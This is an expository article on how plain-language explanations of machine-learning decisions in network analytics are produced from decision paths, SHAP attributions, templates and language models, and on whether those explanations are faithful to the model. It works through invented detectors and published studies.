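# Text explanations of automated decisions in network analytics: how they are written and whether they reflect the model

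## What is explained, to whom, and what it means for the text to be faithful

Network analytics is the use of software to measure a communication network's traffic and equipment and to use the measurements to decide, for example, whether a connection is an attack, whether a fibre route can carry a signal, or whether there is room for another customer. Machine-learning models now make many of these decisions, usually without giving a reason a person can follow. Some systems therefore attach a text explanation, a sentence or paragraph in plain language that gives reasons for the decision. Sometimes a program fills in a fixed template, and sometimes a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes the text.

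The text of an explanation can be wrong even when the decision is right. It may misreport the figures it is based on, those figures may represent the model poorly, or the text may make a false claim about networking. How serious each mistake is depends on what the reader needs the explanation for.

### Three decisions

A network intrusion detection system watches traffic and raises an alarm when some of it looks malicious. Older designs compare traffic with the signatures of known attacks. They miss attacks that nobody has seen before (Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann, 2021, *Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets*), so researchers have turned to models that learn attack patterns from data. These models typically output a score, and the system raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

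In an optical network, the decision is whether to set up a new lightpath, which carries one wavelength of light over a series of fibre links. Every amplifier along the way adds noise, so planning software first predicts whether the receiver will be able to recover the data. A learned model can replace much of the physical calculation behind this prediction. If the predicted signal quality falls below the limit, the software rejects the path, and the engineer has to find another route, a less demanding signal format or a reason to doubt the prediction.

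The third decision, from mobile networks, is how to answer a request for a 5G network slice, a virtual network with its own performance guarantees that runs on equipment shared by many customers. *TriSLA* (Lisboa, Bruno and Both, 2026) describes a controller that assesses each request before committing any resources to it. The sample request is for a virtual-reality streaming slice with a latency of 10 milliseconds, a throughput of 100 megabits per second and 99.9 per cent availability. The controller combines the request with current readings from the radio, transport and core parts of the network, and a model with 19 input features estimates whether the guarantees would hold. The controller then accepts the request, proposes weaker terms or refuses. Of 240 requests on an emulated network, it accepted 123, renegotiated 5 and refused 112.

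A refused slice never runs, so in a live network nobody learns whether it would have failed. Lisboa and colleagues could compare because they also ran a baseline that accepted all 240 requests, and only 123 of those slices kept to their agreements. More decisions are now being made before a failure can be observed. *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (Mehrnia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes forecasts of network performance that trigger admission control and traffic steering before any agreement is breached. An operator judging such a decision may have little to go on besides the stated reason.

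### What a reader does with the reason

Wang, Qureshi and colleagues (2021), in *Applications of Explainable AI for 6G*, name end-users, legal auditors and service providers as the people who need explanations of decisions made by a network's models. An auditor may want to check whether private information, such as nationality, influenced a decision. An end-user wants to know what the decision means in practice. Text explanations in network analytics are mostly written for the provider's own staff, who use them to act on a decision, override it or find a fault in the model.

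Security analysts need explanations to decide how to act. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes alert screening, which takes place in the security operations centres of large organisations, as filtering, prioritising, correlating and contextualising alerts for human attention. According to *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), the volume of alerts, frequent false alarms and time pressure wear down analysts' attention, and missed attacks and needless investigations do unequal harm. An analyst wants to know what the traffic is and whether to escalate, so a text that describes the traffic correctly helps even if it does not reflect how the model reached its score.

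An operator needs more from the text when deciding whether to override a decision. Ericsson's white paper *Explainable AI* describes an operator who asks "why" about a planned sequence of network changes and then approves or rejects it. Suppose a controller refuses a slice because of a high latency reading, and the operator knows the latency probe is broken. The operator will know to overrule the refusal only if the text names the latency reading. If it names processor load instead, because processor load is a common reason for refusals, the operator will let a bad decision stand. *Explainable AI in 6G O-RAN* (Brik, Chergui and colleagues, 2023), a survey of controllers for radio networks, reports that operators' inability to follow such decisions is holding back adoption.

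For debugging, only the model's actual computation matters, as a case in *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) shows. The researchers trained four models on network traffic and used a tool called Trustee to condense each one into a readable set of questions. All four models had the same top questions, which concerned the "time to live", a counter that each router along the way lowers by one. The researchers suspected a shortcut, meaning a feature that separates attacks from normal traffic in the training data only because of how the data was collected. They changed the collection and trained again. Every model then relied on the initial window size, the amount of data that one side of a connection offers to accept at the start, which the researchers judged to be another shortcut. After one more round the models appeared free of shortcuts, though the researchers would not guarantee it. If each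 alarm had come with a plausible explanation based on attacker behaviour, that text would have hidden the fault they were looking for.

### What a flow record contains

Most learned detectors work on flow records rather than single packets. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point within a certain time and share common properties. The standard properties are the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports, and the transport protocol. A measuring device opens a record when it sees a new combination of these five properties and updates the record's counts with each further packet in the flow. It closes the record when a packet signals the end of the connection, when no packet has arrived for some time (often 15 to 30 seconds on busy networks),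 or when the record reaches a maximum age. One long session can therefore produce several records.

NetFlow, which Cisco introduced in 1996, is the most common format. Sarhan and colleagues selected 43 NetFlow fields as a standard set for training detectors. All 43 come from packet headers, not packet content, which encryption often hides. The excerpt below is from a record in *eX-NIDS* (Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues, 2025), which works with flows that a detector has labelled malicious.

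| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| L4_SRC_PORT | 57050 | Port on the side that opened the connection |
| L4_DST_PORT | 80 | Port on the answering side |
| PROTOCOL | 6 | TCP |
| IN_BYTES, IN_PKTS | 1247, 11 | Bytes and packets towards the server |
| OUT_BYTES, OUT_PKTS | 2406, 10 | Bytes and packets back |
| NUM_PKTS_UP_TO_128_BYTES | 17 | Packets of at most 128 bytes |
| FLOW_DURATION_MILLISECONDS | 4294920 | Duration of the flow |
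| DURATION_IN, DURATION_OUT | 47, 47 | Duration in each direction, in milliseconds |
| SRC_TO_DST_AVG_THROUGHPUT | 200000 | Average bits per second towards the server |
| TCP_FLAGS | 27 | All TCP flags in the flow, accumulated |

Port 80 is the conventional port for web traffic. Port numbers once identified the application fairly well, but as Pekár and colleagues explain, web protocols now carry so many kinds of application that a port number alone gives little information about which one is in use. The client's operating system picked the source port, 57050, for this one connection. Of the 21 packets, 17 were small.

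TCP flags are single bits that mark the role of a packet. SYN (value 2) opens a connection, FIN (1) closes it, ACK (16) confirms receipt and PSH (8) asks the receiver to hand over data at once. The value 27 is the sum of all four. Because the field accumulates flags over the whole flow, any connection that opens, carries some data and closes properly can produce a value of 27.

The recorded duration of 4,294,920 milliseconds, nearly 72 minutes, conflicts with the 47 milliseconds recorded for each direction. The throughput field shows that the shorter figure is right. Sending 1,247 bytes in 47 milliseconds gives about 212,000 bits per second, close to the recorded 200,000, whereas sending them over 72 minutes gives about 2. The large number is also exactly 47 less than 4,294,967, the number of milliseconds after which a 32-bit counter of microseconds returns to zero. The software most likely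 computed a duration of minus 47 milliseconds and stored it in a field that cannot hold negative numbers. Neither a detector nor a language model would detect this error unless someone had prepared it to do so.

### From a score to an attribution

Text explanations are often produced in three steps. The decision model, meaning the detector or predictor, computes an output. An attribution method then assigns each input feature a number, its share in that output. Finally, a template or a language model turns the numbers into a narrative. The attribution is a separate computation, not a log of the original one. In TriSLA, the prediction takes 113 milliseconds, and a background process spends another 119 on the attribution while the decision is being sent to the customer. The controller also applies policy rules to the model's estimate. The attribution does not cover those rules, so a refusal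 caused by a rule must be explained from another source.

A small example makes the arithmetic visible. The following detector is invented; nobody has built it, and its numbers describe no real traffic. It uses three features of a flow, each either present (1) or absent (0): A is "many small packets", B is "long duration" and C is "port 80". The detector computes

score = 0.10 + 0.30A + 0.10B + 0.40AB

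and raises an alarm at 0.50 or more. C does not occur in the formula and has no effect. With no feature present the score is 0.10. Many small packets alone bring it to 0.40 and a long duration alone to 0.20, neither of which suffices for an alarm. Both together give 0.90. The term 0.40AB is an interaction: it counts only when the two features occur together, and it belongs to neither of them alone.

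Take a flow with all three features. Its score of 0.90 lies 0.80 above the score of a reference flow with none of them. How much of the 0.80 should go to A, and how much to B? The order matters. If A comes first, it adds 0.30 and B then adds 0.50; if B comes first, it adds 0.10 and A then adds 0.70. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants, takes the average over all orders. For feature i among n features the formula is

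φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when the features in S have their actual values and all others have their reference values. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is how much the score changes when i is added to S. Three features have six orders, few enough to write out.

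| Order of adding | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |

The attribution is A 0.50, B 0.30 and C 0. These values add up to 0.80, the whole difference between the flow and the reference, as Shapley values always do. The attribution splits the formula's 0.40 interaction equally between A and B, adding 0.20 to A's own 0.30 and 0.20 to B's own 0.10.

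SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the most widely used attribution method in this field, applies the same principle to models with many features. The number of sets S doubles with every additional feature, so SHAP software estimates the values or uses the structure of a particular kind of model to compute them. It also commonly replaces the single reference flow with a sample of background records. A different reference gives different values for the same decision.

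### Trees, surrogates, counterfactuals and language models

A decision tree is a model made of nested questions about the input. The reader starts at the top and follows the branch for each answer until reaching a leaf, which holds the decision. A tree with two questions can represent the alarms of the constructed detector. The first question is whether there are many small packets and, if so, the second is whether the connection lasted long. The detector raises an alarm only if both answers are yes. A reader can follow a tree this small without a separate explanation. The model in TriSLA is a random forest that combines 320 trees, which is too many for a person to read together.

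A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to the outputs of a complex one and read in its place. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) describes how to build one by generating new inputs, labelling them with the complex model and fitting a decision tree to the result. In *AI/ML for Network Security* (2022), Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues developed Trustee, which produces such trees for network models. A surrogate's fidelity is the degree to which its outputs agree with the original's, and according to that paper, the hard part is keeping fidelity high in a tree small enough to read. Even perfect fidelity does not show that the two models use the same features. If the long connections in some collection of traffic all went to port 80 and the short ones all went elsewhere, a tree that tested the port instead of the duration would reproduce every alarm of the constructed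 detector on that traffic. *How do I fool you?* (2019) proves that an explanation can match a black box perfectly and still be potentially misleading, assuming that users decide whether to trust a model by the features they see included or left out.

A counterfactual states what the model would have produced for a different input. For the flow with all three features, a short duration would have lowered the score to 0.40 and few small packets would have lowered it to 0.20, with no alarm in either case. A different port would have left the score at 0.90. Ericsson lists "What can be done to obtain a different result?" among the questions that explanations of learned models should answer, and a customer whose slice request was refused would naturally ask it. The answer describes only the model's behavior, so an attacker who shortens a connection can avoid detection and still be harmful.

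A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers train it on very large collections of text and then commonly tune it with human ratings of its answers. Its training text includes a great deal about network attacks, so it can usually supply a reason why any given flow might be malicious. But its only information about a particular detector is what the prompt contains. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) conjectures that tuning on human ratings may work against faithful accounts of a model's own reasoning. This seems fairly likely, because raters can tell whether an explanation sounds right but cannot see the computation it describes.

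### Four questions about one text

Researchers use the word "faithful" for several different things. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that faithfulness to the input, where a text must not depart from the material in the prompt, is often confused with faithfulness to the process by which a model reaches its answer. In network analytics these meanings differ even more, because the language model that writes the text is usually separate from the model being explained, the detector or the controller. Four questions distinguish the meanings. For each question, the right-hand column gives a sentence about the constructed detector's alarm that would fail it.

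| Question | What to hold the text against | A sentence that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the attribution | The numbers from the attribution method | "Long duration contributed most." |
| Faithfulness to the model | The computation that led to the output | "A short connection would have raised the alarm too." |
| Domain correctness | Networks in general and this traffic in particular | "Port 80 is the standard port for e-mail." |
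| Plausibility | The judgement of a reader | "The alarm is due to A." |

Faithfulness to the attribution is the easiest kind to check, since both the text and the numbers are available, and the easiest for a system to enforce. *DeepFaith* (2026), a framework for incident reports in automated cyber defence, constrains the language model to structured evidence from the defence system and verifies each report against it. Its reports contained fewer unsupported claims than those from templates or from language models without these constraints. This result concerns the reports' agreement with the evidence; how well they reflect the defence model also depends on how well the evidence reflects it.

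Most later work defines faithfulness and plausibility as *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) does. A faithful explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its result, and a plausible one convinces people. The paper finds that when a separate text generator learns from human-written explanations, plausibility dominates and faithfulness is not guaranteed. It regards a convincing but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst outcome where legal consequences follow. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) warns against confusing faithfulness with a correct argument for the task (domain correctness), which exists independently of any model. If a detector raises the right alarm for a bad reason, a faithful explanation will report that bad reason.

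The answers differ for GPT-4's text about the flow record above. Houssel and colleagues gave the model the record, told it that a detector had flagged the flow and asked why. One of the eight points in the text correctly gives the TCP flags value as 27, interprets it as SYN, FIN and ACK, and calls it unusual because SYN and FIN do not normally occur in the same packet. It suggests a firewall evasion or a flood of connection requests. The rule about packets is correct, which makes the point plausible, and an analyst in a hurry could well accept it. But the point is wrong about the traffic, because the field accumulates flags over the whole flow and an ordinary web request leaves the same value.

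Nobody can tell from the text whether the explanation is faithful to the detector. GPT-4 had the record but nothing from inside the detector, and there was no attribution to compare the explanation with. GPT-4 also wrote that the flow's long duration may indicate data theft. The recorded 72 minutes are almost certainly a storage error. But if the detector had learned from records with the same error, the huge number could be what triggered the alarm, and an explanation that blamed the duration would be faithful to the detector even though it was wrong about the network.

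Finding out would require examining the detector, and even that doesn't directly show the reasons for its output when the model is large. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanations for language models, notes that researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, such as changing the input and watching the output. These proxies rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models. The constructed detector needs no proxy because its formula is known.

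## Writing explanations from templates and decision paths

A template is a sentence with gaps that a program fills with values. When the decision model is a single decision tree, the program can take those values from the tests in the tree that were applied to a flow, because those tests are the model's whole computation. For most other models, the program has to take the values from an attribution table, and whether the explanation reflects the model then depends a lot on the wording used to describe them.

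### From a path to a sentence

The program follows the flow from the top of the tree to a leaf and records the result of each test as a condition. It merges conditions on the same feature into one range and fills in the template sentences. For example, another invented detector is a tree that applies three tests to a flow with 17 small packets and a duration of 300 seconds.

| Question | Value in the flow | Answer |
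|---|---|---|
| More than 10 small packets? | 17 | yes |
| Longer than 60 seconds? | 300 | yes |
| At most 40 small packets? | 17 | yes |

The leaf at the end of this path carries the label "malicious". Trees often return to a feature they have already tested, as this one does. Each condition allows a set of values, and the merged range is the intersection of those sets, which for small packets is 11 to 40. The finished text could read:

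> The detector labelled this flow malicious. The flow had 17 small packets (the rule covers 11 to 40) and lasted 300 seconds (the rule covers anything over 60).

Ziems, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection*, built a template system for a tree trained on NF-BoT, a dataset of 600,000 labelled flows. The tree checked at most four conditions per flow and classified 98.7 per cent of the test flows correctly. The program wrote one sentence per condition, explaining why the flow took one branch and not the other. It did not merge conditions in the text, though the researchers computed merged ranges to write quiz questions. On the path above, their method would mention small packets twice and leave the reader to combine the limits.

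Every clause in the finished text traces to a step that the tree carried out for this flow. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, write the guarantee as an implication:

for every input x: (x meets all conditions on the path) → (the tree gives x the label of that path's leaf)

The path's conditions are therefore sufficient for the outcome. The invented tree labels any flow malicious if it has 11 to 40 small packets and lasts more than 60 seconds, whatever its port, addresses or byte counts.

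A template guarantees that the explanation matches the decision tree, but not that it describes the traffic correctly. If a record holds a false value, such as the 72-minute duration of the web request that GPT-4 had to explain, the template will print it. Writing "had a recorded duration of" instead of "lasted" avoids the false statement.

### Conditions that the outcome does not need

Suppose that in the invented tree, flows with more than 40 small packets go to a neighbouring leaf that is also labelled "malicious". Tree-learning programs produce such pairs because they choose questions that separate the training examples more cleanly, even when the label stays the same. For example, 85 per cent of the training flows in one leaf might be attacks, and 99 per cent in the other. The upper limit of 40 makes no difference to the label, but an analyst who reads "the rule covers 11 to 40" may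 well conclude that a flow with 50 small packets would not have been labelled malicious.

Izza and colleagues found unneeded conditions in most of the published trees they examined, including textbook examples. One small tree predicts that someone will read a short follow-up message from a known author. It makes the same prediction for short messages from a known author that start a new thread, so "short" and "known author" are enough to explain the prediction. Another tree, for noughts and crosses, comes from software designed to learn the smallest accurate trees, yet one of its paths tests five squares when two would determine the outcome. In the published trees from such software, between 55 and 75 per cent of the paths contained at least one feature that the explanation did not need.

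Izza and colleagues use a simple function to prove that better learning software cannot remove the problem entirely. The function is like a detector that raises an alarm if at least one of m warning signs is present. A decision tree has to test the signs one after another, so if only the last sign is present, the path to the alarm contains m − 1 "no" answers and a single "yes". A template will list all m conditions, although the "yes" alone is enough to explain the alarm. With 20 signs, 19 of the 20 clauses are unnecessary, and each of those 19 reports that a warning sign is absent.

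The program can fix this with a short search before it writes the text. It goes through the features on the path one at a time and lets each take any value. If a leaf with a different label can now be reached, the program keeps the feature; otherwise it drops it. The search takes negligible time in practice. The result can depend on the order in which the program tries the features, because a path may contain several minimal sets of sufficient conditions.

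This search keeps or drops whole features, so it would not correct the text about the invented tree. Assuming that short flows and flows with few small packets are harmless, neither duration nor small packets can be dropped, so the merged range of 11 to 40 small packets would remain. A program has to test each limit separately, before merging, to detect that the upper limit of 40 has no effect. The corrected text would then give "more than 10" as the condition on small packets.

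Even when a text contains no idle conditions, the decision might have been the same without one of the conditions it lists. Suppose the tree also tests the port of short flows and labels those to port 23 malicious. The text still has to include the duration condition, since most short flows don't trigger an alarm. But if the long flow being explained went to port 23, it would have triggered an alarm at any duration. To claim that a condition was necessary for this flow, the program has to change the value, run the tree again and check the label. This takes little compute with a tree, and if the label changes, a template can include the result: "With a duration of 60 seconds or less and everything else the same, the detector would not have raised an alarm."

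### From an attribution table to a sentence

With an attribution table, the program starts from numbers that already summarise the model, and the designer of the template has more to decide. For the alarm of the three-feature detector in the previous section, a careful template might produce this:

> The score is 0.90, which is 0.80 above the score of a flow with none of the three features. Many small packets account for 0.50 of the difference and long duration for 0.30. Port 80 had no effect.

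A typical detector uses 43 NetFlow fields, too many to cover in one paragraph, though three would fit. Research on how many reasons to give is mixed. Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, cite studies in which people preferred short explanations with just enough detail, and one in which expert users wanted every reason, stated briefly. Security analysts are experts but short of time. Reporting a fixed number of features, such as the top three, is easy to program but can mislead when the attribution is spread across many features. If the top three features contribute 0.10 each and twenty others contribute 0.03 each, the text reports 0.30 and omits 0.60. A closing sentence that gives the total for the unmentioned features shows readers how much was left out.

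A template also needs a rule for ties. Sorting software always returns some order, so two features with the same value are ranked by their position in the table. In an example attribution for a wine-quality classifier, fixed acidity has a value of 0.0249 and citric acid 0.0238. Both round to 0.02, and many attribution methods estimate their values by sampling, so a second run could reverse the order. The template should use "about equally" when the gap is smaller than the variation between runs. It should also keep or omit tied features together, since readers will assume that an omitted feature is less important.

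The reference point matters because an attribution explains only how a prediction differs from it. Mariotti, Alonso and Gatt (2020), in *Towards Harnessing Natural Language Generation to Explain Black-box Models*, imagine a dialogue with a customer whose loan application a model has rejected. The model puts the customer's risk of default at 80 per cent. The system explains that the average user's risk is 60 per cent and that low funds and unemployment raise this customer's risk above the average. Those two facts account for the difference of 20 percentage points. If the explanation left out the average, the customer would probably attribute the entire 80 per cent risk to them.

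A template also has to state what a positive number means. In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) write out a SHAP table as a plain list. The text reports that the model predicts a good credit risk and that the most important feature is the credit amount, with a contribution of +0.13. In this table, positive numbers count towards a bad risk. The text therefore presents the strongest point against the prediction as support for it, although every figure is correct.

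### How correct templates mislead

Words for size, such as "slightly", usually depend on thresholds that the designer chose once for all decisions. If a detector's features do not interact, and a feature contributes 0.05 to a flow's score of 0.52, a template that uses "slightly" for any contribution below 0.10 will describe the feature as raising the score slightly. But if the alarm limit is 0.50, there would have been no alarm without that feature, because the score would have been 0.47. The same word would not be misleading for a flow that scored 0.95, which would have raised an alarm even without the feature. A template can avoid this problem by relating each contribution to the distance between the score and the limit.

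"Because" is harder to handle. For a tree path, it can mean that the conditions suffice, which is true. For an attribution, most readers will take it to mean that the score would have been lower by the stated amount without the feature. "The score is 0.50 higher because of many small packets" suggests that the detector from the previous section would otherwise have given 0.40. It would have given 0.20, because the interaction disappears along with the small packets. The word can also make a claim about the model read as a claim about the network. "This flow is malicious because it lasted 300 seconds" sounds like a fact about attacks, but the explanation is based only on how the detector responds to durations.

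In *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on a public set of German credit records. They explained one refusal with LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple linear model to the network's answers for similar cases. LIME returned a weight for each of nine inputs. A template system then turned the weights into text that grouped the inputs into three levels of importance, starting with the most influential, a current account in debit.

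According to the text, the total influence was "81.0% to refuse credit" and 19.0 per cent to give it, and the overdrawn account "produced 40% of the whole decision". These percentages come from the table, where the absolute weights add up to 1.033. The weights towards refusal total 0.836, which is 81 per cent of that sum, and the account's own weight is 0.409, which is 40 per cent. So the 81 per cent is a share of weights, and the network's estimate of the credit risk could be quite different. Many applicants would surely read the figure as the system's confidence that refusing was right. The data listed the record chosen for the test as deserving credit, so the network had made a mistake.

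The researchers showed the table to 16 people and the text to 23. The text group rated their own understanding higher, at 4.35 out of 5 against 3.63. The comprehension questions gave a mixed result:

| What participants had to judge | Table | Text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential input (share correct) | 0.81 | 0.91 | not significant |
| Inputs in favour of credit (share correct) | 0.90 | 0.64 | table significantly better |
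| Inputs against credit (share correct) | 0.93 | 0.83 | not significant |
| Whether the decision was close (1 is correct, 5 is worst) | 2.00 | 1.30 | text significantly better |

The text's layout may explain both significant differences. It put all four inputs in favour of credit in its last sentence, under "minor influences", while the table gave each a positive number. The text also stated the 81-to-19 split, which makes the decision look clear-cut and which readers of the table would have had to work out. With one decision and 39 participants, the study supports only limited conclusions, but it shows that readers can feel better informed by a text while reading some of its content less accurately than they would from a table. Forrest and colleagues concluded that the text should mention only the important inputs instead of all nine.

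### Where templates run out

A long decision path produces a long explanation. Merging conditions shortens it by leaving at most one range per numerical feature, however often the path tests that feature, and dropping idle conditions shortens it further. But if the tree really depends on fifteen features for some flows, the explanations for those flows will still have fifteen clauses.

Templates also add no knowledge of their own. Ziems and colleagues added descriptions of the features to their template texts, but the program could not explain why a feature might separate attacks from normal traffic. Readers also had to know how a tree works to understand sentences about left and right branches. Experts can write a fixed note for each field, for example that the TCP flags value accumulates over the whole flow. Such a note would have prevented GPT-4's mistake about the flags of an ordinary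 web request, and someone has to check it only once. Fixed notes cannot easily cover the meaning of combinations of fields, since 43 fields form 903 pairs.

The path method doesn't produce useful explanations for ensembles. In TriSLA's random forest, a single slice request follows 320 paths, one for each tree. At ten conditions per path, there are 3,200 conditions on 19 features. A program could merge them into a true sufficient condition, because any request inside all the merged ranges reaches the same leaf in every tree. But with so many limits on each feature, the ranges shrink to narrow bands around the request's values. The customer would learn only that the controller refuses requests almost identical to this one. A readable explanation of a forest has to come from an attribution or a surrogate tree, and either way it loses the direct link to the computation.

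### Trained generators and what followed

Template text is also stiff and repetitive, so researchers tried to learn the wording from examples. Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei created a dataset for this purpose, TEXEN, in *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*. They trained ten types of model on 40 datasets and computed attributions with four methods, including SHAP and LIME. Eight computer scientists then described charts of the attributions in their own words. Of the 700 descriptions, 469 passed a manual check for accuracy and completeness, so human-written text may be an unreliable standard unless it is checked first.

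The researchers fine-tuned BART and T5, two language models much smaller than those behind today's chatbots, by continuing their training on the accepted texts. A template first turned the class probabilities and the attribution table into a line of text, with codes such as F4 in place of feature names so that the model could not rely on subject knowledge from its earlier training. The model wrote its paragraph with these codes, and a program then replaced them with the real names.

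The output was fluent but often wrong. Burton and colleagues checked the sentences that eight versions of BART wrote about 30 test cases and found errors in 25 to 42 per cent of them, depending on the version. The error rate was lowest for sentences about the predicted class, at 6 to 15 per cent, and highest for sentences about groups that the text did not list in full, such as "all the remaining features", at 49 to 91 per cent. In one example, the model wrote that all remaining features counted against the prediction when several of them supported it. Writing this sentence correctly requires removing the features already mentioned and checking the sign of every other one, which an ordinary program does without error in a few lines. Giving BART ten features instead of twenty tended to reduce the mistakes.

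The baseline, a plain template, came last on all three automatic scores. On BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human-written text, it scored 0.05, while the trained models scored 0.14 to 0.18. The template copied its contents straight from the table, so it could not have misreported them. The scores measure resemblance to the human texts, and none compares the output with the attribution. Clinciu and colleagues found that word-overlap scores such as BLEU follow human ratings of explanations less closely than meaning-based scores do. Here BLEURT, a meaning-based score, also ranked the template last.

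General-purpose language models have since taken over most of this work because they can turn an attribution table into a fluent paragraph without special training. Cedro and Martens describe them as more flexible than templates, which are rigid, but harder to control and prone to invention. Their example narrative for the credit table gets the direction of each feature right, unlike the list. But it also presents the credit amount as the model's starting point, followed by the applicant's age, although SHAP ranks features by size and contains no information about the order in which a model uses them.

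Many newer systems therefore use a program to find the reasons and a language model to phrase them. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a toolkit for comparing attribution methods on text classifiers, uses its language model to put scores into words, but not to work out why the classifier decided as it did. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) supports this approach with a test on behaviour trees, which organise the conditions and actions that control a robot. A dedicated algorithm found the reasons for the robot's behaviour more accurately on average, and much faster, than language models given everything in one large prompt. The paper acknowledges that a chain of smaller prompts might have done better.

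Templates are still used where a text must stay close to its source. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) puts attributions for language-model answers into fixed sentences that report only the highest-ranked evidence. One version quotes the most influential sentence of the input, another quotes the most influential words, and a third quotes that sentence and its most influential words.

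## Having a language model write from feature attributions

When a language model replaces the template, the prompt has to supply the numbers, explain what they mean and limit what the language model may add. For example, *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks* (Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for optical planning that explains a lightpath's predicted signal quality to the engineer who must accept or override the decision. Two experts rated the system's texts.

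### From the prediction to the screen

The decision model predicts the bit error rate, the share of bits that the receiver would get wrong. It uses XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Its 12 input features include the number of spans (stretches of fibre between amplifiers) and the modulation order (the number of different symbols the transmitter can send). A higher order packs more bits into each symbol but makes the symbols harder to tell apart. On test data, the predictions were off by 0.0001 on average. The predictions in the paper's two examples are only 0.00024 and 0.00045, so an error of that size may make the number being explained substantially wrong.

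SHAP software then computes a value for each feature and an interaction value for each pair of features. A program puts these values and the prediction into a prompt, and a language model writes the explanation. Rezaei and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 32.8 billion parameters that works through intermediate steps before it answers. They ran a quantised version, which stores each parameter in 4 bits. The parameters then take up about 16 gigabytes, compared with 66 at 16 bits, so an operator can run the model on its own hardware.

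The last step is a dashboard that shows the text beside the prediction, the features, the SHAP values and the interaction values. An engineer who doubts a sentence can check it against these values on the same screen.

### What each part of the prompt prevents

| Part of the prompt | What it contains | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The role of interpreter of a SHAP explanation, and the meaning of positive and negative values | Reading a sign backwards |
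| Task | Instructions to pick the two or three most influential features, describe their values and effects, and give advice | Going through all 12 features, or dwelling on minor ones |
| Interaction handling | A rule for features whose effect contradicts domain knowledge | Crediting one feature with the effect of a combination |
| Input | The prediction, the feature values, the SHAP values and the interaction values | Inventing figures |
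| Response structure | An interpretation followed by a conclusion | Leaving out the summary, or changing the layout from one decision to the next |

Like a template, the prompt has to state what a positive value means, because it counts towards a bad outcome in some systems and a good one in others. In the optical system, a positive value counts towards more bit errors. *On Combining XAI and LLMs for Trustworthy Zero-touch Network and Service Management* describes a controller for cloud applications in which a positive value counts towards an acceptable response time. Without this information, a language model may interpret the signs the wrong way round, which reverses every reason in the text.

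Even when the prompt explains the signs, a language model can turn a fact about one path into a false general rule. In *Natural Language Interpretability for ML-Based QoT Estimation via Large Language Models*, Ayoub, Natalino and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT a prompt that defined both signs for the same optical task. In their sample text, ChatGPT correctly reports a negative value for the modulation order, but then adds that a higher order lowers the predicted error rate. Optical engineers know that a higher order raises it. The negative value means only that this path's modulation order lowered the prediction compared with the reference, probably because the order was low.

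Including each feature's own value in the input can help prevent this mistake. In *Enhancing the Interpretability of SHAP Values Using Large Language Models*, an early system by Zeng (2024) gave the language model Mistral 7B pairs of feature names and SHAP values. Nobody can tell from such a pair whether a negative SHAP value for the number of spans comes from a long path or a short one. An example line from the optical prompt includes both the path's 13 spans and the minimum in the data, 2, which suggests that 13 is a lot.

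The optical prompt has the language model choose the two or three most influential features, although an ordinary program could do this by sorting the values. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for bank accounts used to move stolen money, in which a program instead selects the ten largest of 280 SHAP values and states the direction of each. The prompt requires the language model to name the features that support each warning sign it mentions, so a reviewer can quickly find unsupported claims.

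Asking for advice creates a new problem, because an attribution does not show what would happen if the engineer changed something. For a path with a modulation order of 64 and six spans, DeepSeek-R1 recommended lowering the order towards 16 and, if possible, using fewer spans. The SHAP value of +0.0028 for the order is relative to the reference, which need not have an order of 16, so the engineer would have to run the decision model again to find the prediction at 16. The advice also does not mention that the path would carry a third less data at the same symbol rate, because a symbol carries six bits at order 64 and four at order 16.

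### What interaction values add

Rezaei and colleagues describe a SHAP value as the isolated contribution of one feature. But as the three-feature detector in the first section showed, it also includes a share of every interaction the feature takes part in. SHAP interaction values separate those shares. For features i and j among n features, the formula is

φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (2 (n − 1)!) ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

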